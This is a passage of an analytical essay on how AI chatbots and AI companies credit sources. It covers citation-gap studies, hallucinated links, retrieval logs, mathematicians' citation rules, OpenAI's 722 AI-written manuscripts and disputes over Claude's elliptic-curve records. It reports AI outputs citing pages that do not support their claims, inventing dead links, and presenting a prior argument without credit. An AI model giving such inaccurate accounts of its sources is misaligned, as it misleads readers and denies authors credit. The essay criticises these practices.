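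| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no recorded visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Of the 13,929 answers in the sample, 4,170 (29.9%) cited nothing, slightly below the "more than 30%" that Creative Commons reports. Gemini wrote more than half of these uncited answers but only 17% of the sample. For 2,179 of the 4,170, the log showed no page visits, so there was no retrieved page to credit. In the other 1,991, or 14% of the sample, the model visited pages but cited none of them. This 14% is the better measure of how often models fail to credit the pages they retrieve.

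Gemini's 92% may partly reflect how Google delivers its links. Google says Gemini returns a list of sources alongside the text, and developers can use that list to add links to the answer. If some of those links were missing from the text in LMArena's records, the study would have counted the answers as uncited.

GPT-4o seems to cite everything it reads, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that were not in its log, so either the log was incomplete or the model was citing from memory.

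To compare the systems on a similar question, Strauss and colleagues split the expected gap into two parts:

expected gap = probability of any gap × average size of the gap when there is one

For a typical question about current affairs, Sonar left 3.12 pages uncited and Gemini left 3.04. Almost every Sonar answer (99.3%) left at least one page uncited, and the average was about three. Only 70.3% of Gemini's answers did so, but those left out about 4.3 pages on average. GPT-4o's expected number of uncited pages was just 0.18, but that figure is only as reliable as its logs.

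However, a chatbot that opens a page without citing it has not always failed to give due credit, just as scholars don't cite papers they open but don't use. xAI's *Citations*, the documentation for Elon Musk's Grok models, notes that Grok may examine a page and find it irrelevant. The study could not distinguish such pages from those the model used without credit.

### More links, but uneven support

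Chatbots seem to cite more often now. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. Only a relatively small share of the 2,848 responses had no citations, and the four systems cited roughly 7 to 15 sources per response. The questions differ from LMArena's, so comparing the two studies can't show exactly how much the rate has changed, but the 30% figure from 2025 is not a reliable guide to the current rate.

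In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on research questions. They then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts it was cited for.

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
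| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Longer searches made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that the cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still opened and the pages were relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the problem.

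The grading behind these percentages was probably too harsh. An AI model did the grading, and it failed claims that the cited page either contradicted or did not mention. A link at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it. For the relevance test, the grader saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which in a research paper covers little more than the abstract and the start of the introduction. If the same limit applied to the test of facts, some good citations failed because the evidence came later in the paper. The companies have also released stronger models since. Even so, the gap between the share of links that open and the share that support the claim is too large to dismiss.

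In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems from 2024 and 2025 and found that 3–13% of the links they cited had probably never existed. These links did not open, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. In a second test with three models and questions from 32 fields, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

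A working link may also lead to an AI-generated page, which may itself credit nobody. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, who found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated.

### Is missing attribution a design choice?

Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies could close much of the attribution gap if they wanted to. Two models answered each LMArena question, which let the researchers estimate how many more citations a model gave for each extra page it visited. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, or roughly two to five more citations for every ten extra pages. The lowest and highest both came from versions of Perplexity's Sonar. If one company's products differ that much on the same questions, the technology alone can't explain low citation rates.

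Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line program that checks whether a link works, and the share of dead links fell below 1%, so a company that leaves 5% or 10% of its links broken has made little effort to fix them.

But the attribution gap only measures the number of links, and a company could close it by attaching every page to every answer. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations and had the lowest factual support of any commercial model. A better aim would be to cite the pages the model relied on.

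In July 2026, Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined, which develops privacy-preserving ways to query data, argued in *Attribution in the Age of AI* that AI systems can credit their sources well enough, if not perfectly. Retrieval already lets systems attach sources to claims, and research on tracing outputs is progressing. Regulators have begun to require disclosure, and buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly demand a record of what an answer is based on.

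Hardinges and Bejan concede that such links show only which sources support an answer. But researchers can test whether a retrieved page affected the answer by removing it and running the question again. Testing every passage separately might take hundreds of runs per answer, so Hardinges and Bejan describe methods that need less computation. ContextCite removes random subsets of the sources and uses the results to predict the effect of each source. AttriBoT tests large blocks of text first and then smaller ones. Neither method requires retraining the model.

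Their case is therefore convincing for pages a chatbot fetches. It is weaker for training data, because they report that estimates quickly become unreliable as models grow. They hope developers will build future models to preserve information about sources, but that would not help credit the papers already used to train today's models.

### What a link leaves out

Suppose a student asks a chatbot about an argument without knowing that Smith published it first, in a 1975 paper. The model learned the argument in training, partly from her paper. The chatbot searches the web, finds a recent textbook that explains the argument, and links to it. The textbook is a good source for checking the answer. But if it does not mention Smith, she gets no credit for publishing the argument first or for contributing to what the model learned.

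If the search does find Smith's paper, she is better off, but the link may still not name her. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Web search* describe citation data that include the page's address and title but no separate field for its author. Creative Commons recommends giving the title, author, source and licence.

### A company's promise to cite

Could Smith hold a company to its promise that its chatbot cites sources? The five questions give her little to work with.

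1. What is the duty? To link to some pages that support the answer. xAI warns that even with inline citations switched on, the model may not cite anything.
2. Whom does it bind? The firmest wording binds the companies' customers. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show prominent, clickable links, and Anthropic also requires citations when developers show Claude's output directly to users.
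3. How would anyone notice a breach? Readers can find a dead link or an unsupported claim, but they can't see a page that the model read and left out.
4. Who may act on it? OpenAI or Anthropic could act against a developer who hides the links, and dissatisfied users can complain. Smith has no agreement with any of them.
5. What is the sanction? Lost customers and bad publicity.

This is close to an honour system, in which everything depends on the company keeping its word.

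Britain has replaced the promise with a legal duty for Google. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, imposed the rules on 3 June 2026 in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement*. When publishers' content appears in Google's AI-generated results, Google must show clear attribution and an easily visible link, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* lets Google depart from the regulator's interpretation of the rules if it can demonstrate that it still complies, so someone outside the company can demand evidence. But the duty only covers content that appears in search results, so it would not help Smith if the model had only learned from her paper in training.

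### What a retrieval log would show

Readers can't see the pages a chatbot fetches but doesn't cite, so they need a record of them. In a summary of *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), Strauss and three of his co-authors call on companies to publish full retrieval logs. A log would list the query, the pages fetched, a relevance score for each page, and the pages cited. It would also include a hash for each page, a short fingerprint computed from the page's address or text. Anyone who has the same page can compute the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it.

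Suppose the log for the student's question shows that the software fetched Smith's paper and ranked it second, but the answer cited only the textbook, which ranked fifth. Smith would then have evidence that the chatbot had passed over her paper, and could compare the paper with the answer. A publisher that had negotiated payment or links could use such logs to check whether the company was keeping the agreement.

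More detailed records can also show why a citation is missing, which a bare list of web addresses cannot. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a report, comparing what each agent received with what it passed on. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as using a note correctly but dropping its source. The automated method agreed with human judges on 76% of sentences, so it is better at finding weak steps than at settling a dispute over one citation.

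Asking the chatbot the same question again is a poor substitute for a log. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a study of 11,500 queries that compared ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini. The sources varied when researchers repeated a query. On average, two of these systems shared less than a fifth of their combined sources.

Parts of such a log already exist. OpenAI now offers developers a list of all the web addresses its model consulted, often longer than the list of citations, and xAI returns a similar list by default. Anthropic returns the address and title of each search result, along with the page's content in encrypted form. But these records go to the developer who pays for the query, not to the people who wrote the pages.

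An outsider would also have to trust that the list was complete. Some of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its logs, which shows that inconsistencies can expose a bad record. But if a company consistently removed every uncited page, the log would contain no such inconsistency. Website owners could compare a log with their own records of visits, but that fails when the model reads a stored copy of the page, as OpenAI's search tool can. Even a complete retrieval log would not show what the model learned in training.

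Companies have reasons to keep their logs private. Publishers could use the figures to demand higher fees or as evidence in court. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 for using its content in search. Google has particular reason to be cautious because it runs both the dominant search engine and a leading family of models. Competitors could study the relevance scores to learn how a company ranks pages.

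Privacy is a better objection, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, and a list of the pages fetched can reveal the question. That is a reason not to publish individual searches, but a company could still tell Smith how often its chatbot had fetched her paper and how often it had cited it. The British rules are a step towards this because they require Google to give publishers engagement data for content that appears in its AI features. Smith would find it more useful to know how often the chatbot read her paper without citing it.

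## Mathematicians' citation rules and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The academic duty to cite is hard to apply to a company that only releases a model, because it has not published a paper. That excuse no longer works in mathematics, where OpenAI published hundreds of its models' proofs as papers with reference lists during 2026. In the same year, mathematicians drew up citation rules for AI-generated work. No law enforces those rules, so OpenAI's largest release, 722 manuscripts on 6 October, is a good test of what an honour system can achieve.

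### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025. Sixteen scholars from European and American universities wrote it over the following eight months and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

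One value Alper and colleagues want to preserve is that every result has specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. They think AI threatens this because models trained on published work "frequently return outputs that do not properly cite the human works they synthesize". They also object that companies obtained training data by exploiting licences and access arrangements designed without AI in mind, or by violating copyright.

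They place the resulting duty on the mathematicians who use the models. Because AI tools are bad at attributing ideas, anyone who publishes a result obtained with them must try to find and credit the sources "that made a new result possible". If that is impossible, the publication should say so. Human authors alone are responsible for complete and accurate citations, whichever tools they used.

Under this rule, the researcher who got Smith's argument from a chatbot would have to search for it in the literature before publishing. If the search failed, the researcher would have to admit in the essay that the argument came from a model and that its sources are unknown. Smith would still get no credit, but a reader who recognised her argument would have a reason to write in. The rule's weakness is that the admission takes no effort. Alper and colleagues set no minimum for the search, so authors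 could put the same sentence at the end of every paper and stop looking.

The phrase "that made a new result possible" is also ambiguous. It could mean prior sources, which a good search can find, or contributing sources, which nobody can identify from outside a commercial model. If it means contributing sources, almost every paper written with AI would have to include the admission.

Alper and colleagues also want mathematical societies to draft sample licensing agreements that forbid using an author's material as training data without consent, and they want publishing agreements to let authors opt out. If an author does nothing, a consent requirement keeps their work out of the training data, while an opt-out rule allows it in. Consent also doesn't guarantee credit, since an author could agree to training and never be cited.

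The declaration has no enforcement mechanism, and nobody hears complaints or decides whether a company has broken the rules. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that now affects their discipline, and they call on collaborations with industry to meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues. The closest the declaration comes to a penalty is advising mathematicians to consider a developer's conduct when choosing tools, and funders to consider it when paying for joint projects. An institute at Carnegie Mellon University that endorsed the declaration called its recommendations "intentionally modest".

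### What specialists found in August

Two months later, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages containing ten results by Astra, its next major language model. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how specialists responded to the paper.

One result concerns how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the paper presented it as its own. Miller argued that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research and that the missing credit pointed to research misconduct.

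Another result shows that at least one group, in the algebraic sense, is not sofic, which means roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate it. The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. In this case, Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity, in which OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

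OpenAI corrected that wording and announced small updates to the paper. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians".

Miller's complaint is the more serious of the two because it concerns the paper itself. It is harder to say whether the missing citation amounts to plagiarism, because Astra may have learned the argument from Miller's paper or worked it out independently, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which. But the paper should have cited Miller's either way, and Miller could show this by comparing the two documents.

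OpenAI had already had trouble of this kind in October 2025, when, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the former OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact the model had found solutions that were already in the literature, and Weil's post has since disappeared. The episode was embarrassing, but it also showed that a language model can find earlier work that people have overlooked, so a company with such a model can hardly claim that searching the literature is too difficult.

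### The advisory group's rule

In September OpenAI announced that another internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which led to a separate dispute. It had begun training the model only on 28 August. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was working with an independent group on how to communicate the results.

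Martin Hairer, one of the nine members of AGMAI, described the arrangement the next day in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). The group began with OpenAI's response to a public statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Hairer, OpenAI did not approach all of the members itself, does not pay them and does not take part in their conversations. Apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support.

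AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible publication by an AI company would look like and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. "A clear plurality" of respondents, though not necessarily a majority, supported them.

The group began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Its other recommendations are for companies that continue such tests. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company must do the preparatory work, including searching the literature for related ideas. The company should cite "the papers in which the ideas were first introduced", even if the model found an idea independently.

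This is a duty to cite prior sources, and outsiders can check it without seeing any training data. Suppose one of OpenAI's manuscripts uses Smith's argument from 1975. To prove that her paper contributed to the manuscript, Smith would need the training corpus, the weights and a reliable measure of influence. To prove that a citation is due, she needs to

1. identify the step in the manuscript that uses the argument,
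2. produce her paper, which has a date on it,
3. show that the argument is the same, and
4. look through the reference list for her name.

The company can't defend itself by saying that its model produced the argument independently. Only the date of the first paper containing the argument counts, even though 500 later papers repeat it.

The third step can be difficult because specialists may disagree about whether two arguments use the same idea or only similar ones, and a search can miss an old paper in an obscure journal. The rule also covers only ideas that appear in a published proof, not the other material the model learned mathematics from.

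AGMAI accepts that today's models may not attribute ideas as well as mathematicians expect. It thinks companies should still do the best they can, and should also support mathematicians who improve the papers afterwards. It seems right for the company to do the initial work, since it chose to publish and has the models to do the searching.

This rule answers the first and third of the five questions well, because it states a clear duty and any specialist who reads the manuscript can notice a breach. It answers the second only partly. AGMAI addresses any AI company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics, but no company has to accept the recommendations. AGMAI also leaves open who may act on a breach and what sanction they may impose.

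### What OpenAI released

A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents. They fall into 372 families, each about one problem or a group of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and has settled special cases of another 27%. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie.

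OpenAI mentions citations twice in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It says that the repository comes "with protocols for paper revisions and citations", and it commits to improving the papers' citations and exposition in future releases.

The protocols seem mainly to cover how others should cite OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, reports that each paper has its own citation block and that all earlier versions will stay public. The commitment to better citations does concern earlier human work, but OpenAI gave no standard for judging the improvement. It said it had "drawn on" AGMAI's recommendations but did not say it would follow them.

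| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Tried about 4,000 problems on an unreleased model and said such testing should continue |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first published each idea | Included reference lists and promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction | Promised better exposition in future releases |
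| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, keeps old versions public, and is looking at community-run alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| Name the model and give the time and estimated cost | Called it "an internal frontier model" and estimated the computing effort, on average three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
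| Formalise proofs as far as possible, so that a computer can check them | Supplied complete formal proofs for 42% of the results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published the number attempted, so readers can see that about nine in ten did not lead to a result |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, with existing non-profits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

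OpenAI did best on reporting the number of failures, which companies usually prefer not to mention. It did worst on the prompts, publishing only ten out of 372, or under 3%. Publishing the rest would have been little trouble, since, according to Constantin, OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Prompts matter for credit because they show what a person told the model. If a prompt contained Smith's paper or a hint from a colleague's seminar, readers can identify the source of the idea without influence scores. If it contained only the problem statement, they can rule out the prompt as the source. For the other 362 results, readers have to trust OpenAI about what the prompts contained.

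OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, too little time to set up an independent repository or have specialists revise 722 reference lists. But the company chose the release date, and the lack of time does not excuse leaving out the prompts, which it must have had already.

### What 16,576 references can and cannot show

The manuscripts do cite people. DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, counted 16,576 references in the 722 manuscripts on the day of the release, to works by 9,399 human authors. That is

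16,576 / 722 ≈ 23 references per manuscript,

or about 45 for each family of results. Anyone who imagined that OpenAI had published bare proofs without acknowledging earlier mathematicians was wrong.

Citation counts are a less reliable guide to who deserves the credit. DePue ranks authors by how often the manuscripts cite them. Ben Morris and Shing-Tung Yau share twentieth place with 58 citations each. Yau's come from 37 manuscripts in 22 families, while Morris's come from 14 manuscripts in only two families. If OpenAI had written up those two families as fewer papers, Morris would probably rank much lower, even though his contribution would be the same.

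A count also cannot reveal omissions. Call the works that a manuscript ought to cite D, and the works on its list L. The number missing is

omissions = |D| − |D ∩ L|

where the bars mean "the number of works in" and D ∩ L is the set of works that are in both. DePue's figures give the size of L and nothing else. Suppose a manuscript ought to cite 25 works and lists 23. Perhaps it lists 23 of the right ones and leaves out two. Or perhaps 13 are right, ten are padding, and 12 are missing. The count is 23 in both cases. When an author adds one forgotten paper, as Miller wanted, the count rises by one, which nobody would notice in a total of 16,576.

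To find omissions, someone has to work out D independently, and that takes a specialist. Fortunately it doesn't take 722 of them. An auditor could draw 30 families at random and ask one specialist to check a manuscript from each. If one family in ten had left out an important earlier paper, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

A sample that small gives only a rough estimate. Three failures in 30 would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. But the sample would be far better evidence than any count, and AGMAI or a mathematical society could organise it in a few weeks.

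The best-documented checks of individual bibliographies are still those of the August paper, which covered ten results. Scrutiny of the 722 manuscripts has focused mostly on whether the proofs are right. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but not whether the proof credits earlier work.

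Some of the manuscripts also build on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions (a version of Hilbert's tenth problem) depends on two other new results in the release. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. If this continues, human work will drop out of the reference lists, as Bachman predicted.

### Criticism, boycott and correction

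A specialist who finds a missing reference can complain in public, refuse to work with the company, or ask it to correct the manuscript.

Public criticism has worked quickly so far. OpenAI changed its claim about a decade without progress soon after specialists objected. A company that uses mathematics to advertise its models has good reason to respond, because an accusation of plagiarism undermines the advertising. Criticism therefore works best for results the company is promoting and for researchers whom journalists call. Smith, whose argument might appear on page 40 of a manuscript few people read, would struggle to interest anyone. OpenAI is also unlikely to lose many subscribers over a missing reference, even though a young mathematician could lose a job over it.

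AGMAI could give a complaint more weight, since OpenAI has publicly relied on its advice. The group told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, and other readers that the October release was a beginning and not a completion, and warned that private models could create a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else. This criticism addresses the practice as a whole. The group would be more useful to researchers like Smith if it also took up individual complaints about credit.

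The organised refusal comes from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), run collectively by mathematicians at all career stages. AHM announced its founding in September in *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), which gives its main goal as protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish anything written by an AI model, and can also promise to keep AI out of their core mathematical work. By 21 October, AHM had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had given up AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026).

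The day after the October release, AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's central request, to stop testing advanced problems on private models. It did not identify any missing citations.

AHM objects to AI companies doing mathematics in this way at all, so it would presumably continue its boycott even if all 722 reference lists were perfect. Its members may well be right to boycott OpenAI, but a sanction encourages a company to cite properly only if proper citation would end it.

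The boycott also has limited power to stop OpenAI from producing proofs. If one prompt to one agent is enough to produce a paper, OpenAI does not need many mathematicians to produce more. It needs them to check the results, explain them and persuade other people that they matter. If leading specialists in a field refused to do that work, it would hurt OpenAI, though AHM's thousand members are a small part of the profession.

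Correcting the record is the most direct remedy, and OpenAI could add a missing reference as quickly as it has withdrawn flawed manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three in less than 24 hours and publicly explained why.

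But nobody can make OpenAI do so. At a journal, an editor who did not write the paper decides whether it needs a correction. OpenAI produced these manuscripts, published them and controls the repository, so a neglected author has to appeal to OpenAI itself. This is a strong argument for AGMAI's recommendation of a repository outside the companies' control. The group also suggested that the repository allow comments. Smith could then post her complaint beside the manuscript, where readers would see it even if OpenAI did nothing.

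### OpenAI gives up academic credit

On 26 October OpenAI changed how it publishes. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results, on the Kakeya conjecture in harmonic analysis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science and the theory of quarks and gluons in physics. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand the results.

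Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that the company also said it does not "seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by our internal models". This may be generous, and it answers the complaint that OpenAI was competing with academics for recognition. But declining credit for its own results doesn't credit the researchers whose work it used, just as a scholar who publishes anonymously still has to cite sources. Declining credit also weakens reputation as a sanction, because a company that doesn't want academic credit can't be punished by losing it.

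The shepherds may nevertheless improve citation more than anything else OpenAI has done. The physics group decided to hold back the AI-written text and write up the work itself. If its members publish under their own names, the customs of citation apply to them in full, with the usual penalties. They also know the literature, since, according to Pearl, OpenAI often approached the scholars whose work its models were building on.

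The drawback is that the duty to search the literature moves from the company to the academics. AGMAI had asked companies to do this search themselves before releasing anything, but they could easily use the phrase "raw research data" as a reason to skip it, because nobody expects raw data to come with a good bibliography. OpenAI did post its manuscript on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so readers first saw that result in the company's own version.

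OpenAI concedes that its choice of shepherds determines who gets involved first and gives them information that others lack. This also affects credit. Researchers inside a group can make sure that it cites their papers. A rival outside may not learn until publication that the proof uses her idea, by which time other people have begun citing the version without her name.

Some mathematicians think disputes over credit matter less than they seem to. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a blog post about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November, Persiflage (2026) expects that customs for assigning credit "will evolve organically" and that today's squabbles over recognition will come to look peculiar. Persiflage also thinks that people who prove theorems for personal glory are in the wrong field, and that those who want to understand mathematics have much to look forward to.

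This may be true of credit for a proof that a machine helped to find, but it is less convincing for citations of prior sources. Academic careers still depend partly on citations, and Alper and colleagues warn that students and early-career mathematicians often suffer most from the disruption. Even a reader who cares only about understanding the mathematics needs the references. A mathematician would go to Miller's 2016 paper to learn how the argument about packing balls works, and without the citation would have to find it by luck.

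## The elliptic curve record and the Navier–Stokes dispute

Stephen Miller could back up his complaint by comparing OpenAI's published proof with his own paper. Two other disputes in 2026 were harder to settle. In August, a team using Anthropic's Claude published two record-breaking elliptic curves without explaining how it had found them. In September, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, asked whether OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem had drawn on drafts that he and Levent Alpöge had put into Codex, the company's coding tool. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also helped to find the curves.

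### The record before Claude

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists look for its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. They can construct more of these points by drawing straight lines through the ones they know. The rank is the number of independent points they need to construct all the rest, with finitely many exceptions.

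Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and curves of high rank are very hard to find. Mathematicians took 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29, as Bischoff reports in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

The usual search begins with a family of curves. A simple example is y² = x³ − t²x + 1, where every curve passes through two known points, (0, 1) and (t, 1). The mathematician then looks for values of t that give extra points. *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion* (Elkies and Klagsbrun, 2020) describes how its authors run such searches and credits the original method to the mathematician Mestre.

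Noam Elkies had built a far better family, whose curves come with 17 independent points. In 2006 he found a curve of rank at least 28 in that family, at t = −9529/5471. Zev Klagsbrun later persuaded him to resume the search, according to the science magazine Quanta. In 2024 they found a curve in the same family with 12 independent points beyond the family's 17, for a total of 29, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024). The US National Science Foundation had supported Elkies with several grants, and its public repository holds the 2020 paper.

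### A curve without a method

On 20 August 2026, someone using the name "ranksunbounded" posted *curve #273*, with a rank of at least 30, to the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard. Three days later the cryptographer Ava Howell posted *curve #302*, with a rank of at least 31. Both entries give the equation and a list of independent points, so anyone with suitable software can check the claims. In her one line of commentary, Howell credits Claude, Alpöge and herself, and mentions no method or earlier work. Bischoff reports that Alpöge and Howell used an unreleased version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt.

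The research organisation Epoch AI had set rank 30 as a challenge for AI. Its *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* expresses the hope that a solution would come from "a useful new idea". Epoch AI has marked the challenge as solved, although a list of points doesn't show whether the solution came from a new idea.

This makes it hard to apply AGMAI's rule that companies should cite whoever first published an idea. Readers can see the ideas in a proof, but they can verify a curve without knowing where it came from. The people who run the leaderboard already ask users to acknowledge their institute and the federal grant behind it, and could help by also asking them to name the methods behind each curve.

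Mathematicians withheld details long before AI. Elkies did not publish the equation of his family of elliptic curves for twenty years, but he explained in 2007 how he had searched that family, so others could tell whose work his records depended on.

### Reverse engineering the curves

The obvious suspicion was that Claude had simply searched Elkies's family for longer. One can test this with a number called the j-invariant, which stays the same when one rewrites a curve in different coordinates:

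j = 1728 × 4A³ / (4A³ + 27B²)

In a family, A and B depend on t, so j does too. The analyst sets the family's formula for j equal to the record curve's value and solves for t. If no fraction solves the equation, the curve does not belong to the family. Elkies (2026) reports in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* that the curves of rank 30 and 31 are not in his family. When he wrote this on 25 August, Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method.

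In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a video that gave a different answer. In it, Alvaro Lozano-Robledo said someone else had shown that the curves exploited the work of Elkies, and of Elkies and Klagsbrun. He called it unfortunate that this person had had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude".

This is consistent with Elkies's test, which rules out one family but not the techniques for building and searching such families. Claude could have used the same techniques on a new family. But the quoted remark is second-hand evidence. It doesn't identify the analyst or the feature that revealed the method, and it includes no reply from Anthropic. It is a good reason to ask Alpöge and Howell for their method, but it doesn't prove what the method was.

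For proof, an outsider would need a dated publication of the earlier method, the new curve, and a feature of the curve that the method explains much better than chance does. The strength of such a match is

P(match | the team used the method) / P(match | it did not)

A ratio near 1 provides almost no evidence. The ratio would be very large if an analyst found a family that contains Claude's curve, accounts for many of the curve's 31 points at once, and follows a construction from Elkies's papers, because a curve would be very unlikely to belong to such a family by chance.

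Even then, the analyst would not know how the team got the method. Claude could have learned it from the papers or worked it out independently, or Alpöge and Howell, who both know the field well, could have suggested it. Elkies and Klagsbrun would deserve a citation in all three cases, so the analyst doesn't need Claude's training data.

Reverse engineering also seems to be getting easier. Elkies had expected someone to reconstruct the equation of his family of curves from his published description, as a difficult exercise. To his surprise, nobody did until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein sent him an equation he had found with the help of Claude and Grok. If AI models can help solve a puzzle that was open for almost twenty years, uncredited authors can use them to look for traces of their work in a company's results.

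The earlier record-holders soon regained the record. According to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026), Ritik Jain and Samuel Li found several more curves of rank at least 31, simpler than Claude's by one standard measure. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li then found a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer announced on 17 October and Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists under their names. But holding the record again does not give them credit for the method behind Claude's curves. The duty to give credit also applies to these three, who should cite any idea they drew from those curves.

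Anthropic took more care with another result that summer, on the Riemann zeta function. It reported that Claude had downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the mathematician James Maynard praised the company for "giving due credit to various previous works". Crediting earlier work on the elliptic curves in the same way would have taken a few sentences.

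### Buckmaster's question and OpenAI's answers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a $1 million prize for determining whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

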